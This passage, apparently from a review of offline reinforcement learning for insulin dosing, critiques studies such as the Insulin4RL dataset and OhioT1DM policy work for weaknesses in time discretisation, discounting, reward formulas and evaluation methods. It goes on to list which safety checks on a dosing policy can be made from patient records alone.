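The researchers propose three mechanisms. First, binning creates false sequences of events that make harmful doses look beneficial, and the policy learns to give them. Second, interpolation trains a policy as if it could change the dose often. The simulator allowed rates of up to 0.5 units a minute, so a maximum rate meant to last 10 minutes delivers 5 units, but 60 if it is held for two hours, which is more than a day's insulin for many adults. Third, treating a two-hour infusion as 12 decisions gives the policy 12 chances to make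 an error that leads to an unfamiliar state. This could explain why policies trained on interpolated data did worse than expected even when they could adjust the dose every 10 minutes.

The trial didn't test these mechanisms separately. It also used random intervals, whereas clinicians return sooner when a patient is deteriorating, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulator may be more sensitive to lost information than a real ward. The policies trained on a four-hour schedule were never tested on one, so part of their loss comes from the change in schedule. The test is still fair if the hospital would use them at irregular times.

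### Insulin4RL

Two of the same researchers then released a set of real records that keeps the original timing (Frost and Harris, 2026, *Insulin4RL*). They extracted 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients from the same hospital's intensive-care data. They count every glucose measurement as a decision, because that is when a clinician would probably consult a dosing program. They label each decision by whether staff left the infusion alone, stopped it or changed its rate over roughly the next half hour.

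Frost and Harris removed any change of more than 5.5 units an hour to keep models within a safer range. Their policies choose from 14 sizes of change, up to 5 units an hour. Stopping the infusion is exempt from the limit, according to the Frost and Harris dataset page, so a policy can take a patient from 12 units an hour to zero, but not from 12 to 4. It can also raise the rate by 15 units an hour over three successive readings, adding 5 at each. Because the limit is built in, the absence of very large changes is not evidence that a policy has learned caution.

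They trained conservative and implicit Q-learning under two assumptions about time. One version multiplied future rewards by 0.95 for each decision, however far apart the decisions were. The other multiplied them by 0.999 for each minute. The two agree when decisions are about 51 minutes apart, but not otherwise:

| Patient | Weight on a later reward, discounted by decision | Weight, discounted by minute |
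|---|---|---|
| Measured every 15 minutes, reward two hours away | 0.95⁸ = 66% | 0.999¹²⁰ = 89% |
| Measured every four hours, reward four hours away | 0.95 = 95% | 0.999²⁴⁰ = 79% |

Discounting by decision therefore makes a policy more short-sighted when staff measure glucose often, which is probably when the patient is unstable. In the FQE results, every Q-learning policy scored higher than the clinicians. The two versions of each method scored differently, and implicit Q-learning with discounting by minute scored best.

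Frost and Harris conclude that the policies learned different behaviours. That seems likely, but they infer it from a difference in estimated reward and don't compare the doses. Their account suggests that they scored each version with its own discounting, in which case some of the difference may come from the scoring. They also report that FQE agreed well with the reward recorded under the clinicians' own dosing. This is a sensible check, but FQE may be less accurate for a policy that doses differently.

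An evaluator could easily compare the doses by running both policies on the same held-out states and counting, for example, how often each one stops the infusion when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. If one policy stopped it in 90 percent of these cases and the other in 60 percent, a clinician would know which to worry about. Even a perfectly accurate reward estimate would not include this information.

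The reward formula shows why. For a glucose reading G, the score is:

R = max(0.051 − 0.1 × f(G)², 0.51 − f(G)²)

Here f is the same rescaling of glucose as in the low and high blood glucose indices, with its zero at about 112 mg/dL.

Frost and Harris say that their transformation heavily penalises low and high glucose, but the formula as printed takes a maximum that selects the milder of two penalties, a tenth the size of the other. A reading of 112 mg/dL earns 0.51 points and a reading of 40 loses 0.31, so a patient whose readings alternated between the two would average +0.10, compared with −0.03 for a patient who stayed at 180. The resampling study uses a formula of the same shape and describes it as making positive rewards larger. With either formula, a policy could earn a high reward while causing repeated severe lows, and an accurate FQE estimate would reproduce that reward.

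The only result in *Insulin4RL* about individual doses comes from behaviour cloning. The cloned policy's predicted changes differed from the clinicians' by an average of 0.61 units an hour, slightly more than one step on the scale of available changes. It was best at predicting when clinicians would stop the infusion and worst at predicting when they would leave the rate unchanged. Frost and Harris suggest that clinicians differ most about when to make no change. If so, a small change where the clinician made none is weak evidence of a fault in a policy, but it is worth investigating a policy that keeps an infusion running where clinicians reliably stop it.

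### Records from people with type 1 diabetes

For type 1 diabetes, researchers often use the OhioT1DM records, which cover eight weeks of glucose, insulin and daily events for each of 12 people. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) applies a new general learning method to them. Since nobody knows the true process that generated the readings, the paper reports each method's improvement in estimated reward, averaged over 50 repetitions. The new method had the largest improvement for all but one or a few patients, and the paper names patient 552 as the exception.

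The repetitions show how much the estimate varies between runs, but an estimator that is always too optimistic would also give consistent results. The improvement also has no clinical unit, and a clinician can't tell from it whether the policy raised someone's insulin by 10 percent or doubled it.

For basal control, Emerson and colleagues could measure the change in time in range directly, because both their records and their test patients came from a simulator. A simulator also lets researchers compare estimated and actual rewards for a group of policies before they apply the estimator to real records. They need to check the size of the estimates as well as the ranking, because the ranking would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true reward.

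Deng and colleagues built a simulator for each of the six people in OhioT1DM with heart-rate data. They did this by fitting a physiological model that includes meals, insulin and exercise to seven weeks of records. They then trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning and TD3-BC and ran them on the simulators. Both methods increased the share of time that glucose was between 80 and 180 mg/dL for all six people compared with the recorded treatment.

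This allows more than a value estimate does, but the test is not independent of the training data. The model's parameters can change over time to fit the recorded glucose, so they may absorb the effects of a forgotten snack or an unrecorded illness. In the equations, extra insulin always lowers glucose, which avoids one error found in neural forecasters, but a good fit doesn't show that the size of the effect is right. Deng and colleagues also smoothed the records to hourly steps, which is a concern given the resampling study. They acknowledge that only one of the six people had notable lows, so the results are more informative about treating high glucose than about preventing hypoglycaemia.

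Deng and colleagues' description of the doses is more informative than the rewards. The policies gave more insulin to the people whose glucose was often high and less to the person who had lows. In most patients the dose rose roughly in line with glucose, whereas the recorded doses showed no such trend. They call this better synchronisation, but the recorded pattern may be reasonable, because people who take a bolus before eating give their largest doses while glucose is still normal. A policy that receives only the last five glucose readings can respond to a meal only after glucose starts to rise, and it has no direct information about the insulin it has already given.

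They also report that the policies rarely gave the maximum dose. How reassuring this is depends on the maximum, which they describe in two ways. In one passage, it is 0.09 units a minute, or 5.4 units an hour, based on the highest rate in the records. In another, they say they doubled the highest recorded rate to give the policies more freedom. If they doubled it, a policy could exceed every dose in the records and still stay well below the maximum.

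### Which checks work without running the policy

An evaluator who has only records can still feed each recorded state to a policy and write down the dose it would give. That is enough for any check that concerns one decision at a time:

| Check | Possible on records alone? |
|---|---|
| Dose sizes, and the share of zero and maximum doses | Yes, for the situations in the records |
| Agreement with the clinician's dose | Yes |
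| Rules about glucose and its trend, such as no bolus when glucose is low and falling | Yes, if the situation occurs often enough |
| Rules about insulin on board | Only partly |
| Total daily dose and insulin stacking | No |
| Stress scenarios and removal of a dose | No |

Agreement with clinicians is the easiest of these measures to compute on a large scale. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared the doses chosen by their type 2 diabetes policy with more than 74,000 recorded doses. The mean absolute error was 1.10 units in their main test set and 1.20 units in data from elsewhere.

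The checks in the lower half of the table fail because the recorded state reflects the clinician's earlier doses, not the policy's. Suppose a patient's glucose stayed at 250 mg/dL for six hours because the clinician gave too little insulin. A policy might recommend a 3-unit correction at every hourly reading, for a total of 18 units. In live use, the first correction would have lowered glucose and appeared as insulin on board. The policy might then have given nothing more, or it might still have given all 18 units. The records can't show whether the policy would stack insulin, so the evaluator needs a simulator that applies the policy's own doses and updates the patient's state.

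The simulator must also reproduce the timing of real decisions, or testing in it will miss the failures that binning caused. Patient records document infections, steroid treatment, interrupted feeding and other events that most diabetes simulators omit. If a policy recommends raising an infusion for a real patient whose glucose was 75 mg/dL and falling, an evaluator can ask a clinician about that dose without simulating what would have happened next.
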